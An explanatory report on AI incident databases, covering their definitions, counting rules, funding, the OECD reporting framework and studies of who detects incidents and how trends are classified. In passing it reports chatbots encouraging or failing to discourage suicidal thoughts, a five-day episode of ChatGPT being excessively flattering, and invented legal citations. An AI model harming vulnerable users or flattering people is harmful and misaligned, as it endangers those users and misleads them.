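The OECD's monitor examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps 10 to 30, depending on which OECD figure one uses. By mid-2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, based on stories that the OECD does not verify.

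The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk (OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*). It now accepts confidential reports from the public and reviews them before adding them. AIAAIC especially requests cases in which harm is demonstrable or secrecy contributed to a controversy (AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*). By 2024 the repository had more than 1,500 entries (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*).

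Funding is a weak point. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, supports the OECD's monitor. The AIAAIC Repository has reserved its data on impacts for premium members, according to beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. The AI Incident Database has grants for particular projects but still lacks steady income, so it is trying a one-year partnership with AI safety and compliance organisations, which get early access to its data and a say in its development. Some of these partners may sell services to companies that appear in the database. The published editing rules offer some protection, because outsiders can check whether an entry follows them.

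### What counts, and how many times

Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions that the databases use with the one in the AI Act.

| Definition | What counts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | Included |
| OECD | An event or circumstance in which AI leads, even indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Listed separately, as hazards |
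| AIAAIC Repository | A disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Included |
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Excluded |

Suppose a hospital program recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. If the patient takes it and falls ill, the event fits every definition of an incident. If a nurse notices in time, the AI Incident Database would call it a near harm and the OECD would call it a hazard. If the program's own safety limit blocks the dose, the AI Incident Database would normally leave the event out, because its editors count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented it. Hospitals seldom announce a wrong dose that nobody took, so the databases would probably record neither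 of these near misses.

The databases also count repeated coverage differently. Suppose newspapers report a chatbot user's death in March, a lawsuit by the family in June and a settlement in January. The AI Incident Database would list one incident with three reports. The OECD's monitor might list three events, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and later articles are likely to become separate events.

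The AI Incident Database can also make many harms look like one. Its editors may record a whole campaign as a single incident, and they avoid creating an entry for every image or victim, so the millions of sexualised images that Grok made could count as one incident, as could a single fake video of a politician. When the same system causes a similar harm again in a similar way, the editors can record a "variant". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed this category and another for "issues", meaning risks that have not yet led to a known event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) found that some patterns of harm are inherently ambiguous to record, even with such rules.

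### The OECD's common reporting framework

In 2025 the OECD published a framework for incident reports, with 29 criteria, that it hopes countries and industries will share. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its criteria cover how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. Reporters can say whether the AI caused the harm directly or only contributed, and whether people relied on it too much, misused it or made a mistake. They can also describe faults in the data, the model or the wider system.

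Companies using the European Commission's template for serious incidents initially report much less. They describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the definitive explanation to a final report, which suits a company that has only days to file. But the template covers harm to users, whereas the OECD's framework also covers groups such as children, businesses and trade unions. The difference matters for a hiring tool, because its user is the recruiter, not the rejected applicant.

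The OECD already uses some of the framework's criteria in its monitor, where a language model fills them in from news articles. An article may include the country and the victims, but it will rarely cover how a model's training data contributed to the incident. The framework will be more useful once people with first-hand knowledge fill in the criteria, and the OECD is developing a public submission process for this.

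### Who discovers the incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to examine whether organisations had been monitoring the systems that failed. They started with 1,365 records, kept incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removed malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480. They then used software to search the news reports and the database's fields for evidence of the monitoring, reporting and repairs that the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary American framework call for.

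| Finding | Incidents | Share of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own monitoring detected the incident | 24 | 5.0% |
| No evidence of post-market monitoring as in Article 72 of the AI Act | 370 | 77.1% |
| Evidence of continuous monitoring | 45 | 9.4% |
| Evidence of a recall, suspension or removal | 276 | 57.5% |

Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456 incidents. Organisations mostly withdrew systems after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. The software found at least some evidence of Article 72 monitoring in 87.5% of the incidents that organisations had detected themselves, but in only 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective improvement available.

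That comparison is partly circular. The software counted how an incident came to light as part of the evidence of Article 72 monitoring, so an organisation that found its own incident was more likely to pass. The researchers showed that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't rule out the scoring as a partial cause.

Relying on keywords is a further weakness. A reporter covering a crash has little reason to mention the manufacturer's monitoring plan, so a plan may exist even if no article refers to it. An article can also contain the word "suspension" only because critics demanded one that the company refused. The researchers have not yet checked the software's coding against the judgement of legal experts.

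The results do not show that 77.1% of the organisations broke the law, because Article 72 covers only high-risk systems and did not begin to apply until August 2026, after the study appeared. Mumtaz and colleagues label these incidents "non-compliant" but say they are not making legal findings.

The 5% figure has a different problem. If a company finds a fault and quietly fixes it, the incident never enters the database. Suppose companies detect 1,000 incidents themselves and outsiders detect 600, but only 24 of the first group and 456 of the second become public:

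- Share that companies detected, in the database: 24/480 = 5%
- Share that companies detected, in reality: 1,000/1,600 = 62.5%

Figures from inside the industry look more like the second line. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents, which suggests that automated monitors caught most of the others. But these were production incidents, typically faults that slow or interrupt a service. The AI Incident Database excludes ordinary outages, which software detects far more easily than biased decisions. Some of the people who reported incidents may also have been the companies' own engineers.

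The 5% therefore reflects both how rarely companies find AI failures and how rarely they disclose the ones they find. It is still good evidence that the public learns of these failures mainly from people outside the companies.

### When the count goes up

The OECD's monthly count of incidents and hazards has been rising, but this could reflect heavier use or more press coverage as well as greater danger. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, others come and go, and others decline. A theme can decline because the press has lost interest, even though the harm continues.

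The classification framework that Mengesha and colleagues propose separates harm from exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. An analyst first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two periods and compares the trends, with four possible results:

- Escalating: harm per use is rising, and use is steady or rising.
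- Mitigating: use is rising, but harm per use is steady or falling.
- Concentrating: use is falling, but harm per use is steady or rising.
- Receding: harm per use is falling, and use is steady or falling.

If the evidence is too weak to choose, the analyst leaves the question unclassified.

The researchers tried this on conversations in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, to find out how often the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database they found 2 cases for 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries about general problems, one based on OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

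They then made a separate estimate from surveys, traffic figures and OpenAI's published percentages.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The best label is "mitigating", because use grew faster than harm. Allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, the researchers gave that label a probability of 59%, compared with 10% for "escalating" and 32% for unclassifiable.

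The totals are probably too high. They apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and the failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were challenging. The direction of the trend is more believable if those errors were about the same in both years. Even then, "mitigating" is a poor description of a year with 1.6 million more harmful conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues warn readers to look at the totals as well as the label. Comparing whole years also hides short episodes, such as the five days when ChatGPT became excessively flattering.

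### What came before a withdrawal

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, used incident databases, among other sources, to find campaigns against harmful algorithms up to the end of 2023. They studied 40 of these systems in detail. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, at least in one place. The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in this order:

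1. Discovery: people learn that the system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh had tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a report made it public.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and home care nurses estimated how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
3. Dissemination: critics bring the problem to a wider audience, often through the press.
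4. Dialogue: the owner answers, or tries to discredit the critics.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair, keep or abandon the system.
6. Death: the organisation stops using the system, though its past decisions usually stand.

Publicity often led owners to repair or withdraw a system, while complaints they settled in private were less likely to have that result. Oregon had spent four years testing a program that predicted child maltreatment before the Associated Press published a story about it. A US senator then asked the state about racial bias, and Oregon halted the pilot two weeks after the story.

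Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to stop using them. Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop, but this took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement.

Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases from a range of fields, and a campaign that nobody noticed leaves few documents, so it would be wrong to conclude that 60% of such campaigns succeed. The same caution applies to the 57.5% of incidents in which Mumtaz and colleagues found a recall or suspension. Public sources may also leave out an owner's private reasons for stopping, such as cost or pressure from shareholders.

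### Recurrences, odd cases and slow effects

A database can show that a known harm keeps happening. For example, lawyers have filed court documents containing citations that AI invented. The AI Incident Database counts such a filing as an incident, but not a false citation caught in a private draft. Its entries give a minimum number of cases, and a law firm that reads them cannot claim that the danger is new. The entries cannot show whether the risk per document is rising or falling. For harms as common as sexual deepfakes, individual reports add little, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data instead.

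The most useful entry for identifying an unforeseen harm may be one that fits no existing category. A researcher who finds a strange case can search for similar ones in other countries, and three might be enough to justify an investigation. But nobody has a duty to look for such clusters, and the database's editors cannot demand a company's logs.

Many odd cases will never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions for an incident to enter one. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and the database must pick up the report and find it within scope. If half the remaining cases met each condition, one in 64 would meet all six. New harms are especially likely to fail the second condition, because people do not yet connect them with AI. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that databases also tend to overrepresent English-language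 news, famous companies and dramatic events.

Slow and diffuse effects hardly appear in these databases. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No resident can afford to challenge it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Some effects would not count as incidents even if researchers measured them. If a social media feed makes millions of voters slightly more hostile, there is no single event to record, and the AI Incident Database would class the study that found the effect as an issue rather than an incident.

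The OECD's definition is broader because it includes "circumstances" and harm to communities, but its monitor still depends on news reports. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These would bring in some cases the press ignored, such as a successful challenge to the credit-scoring model, but only after someone had noticed the pattern and taken it to an authority.
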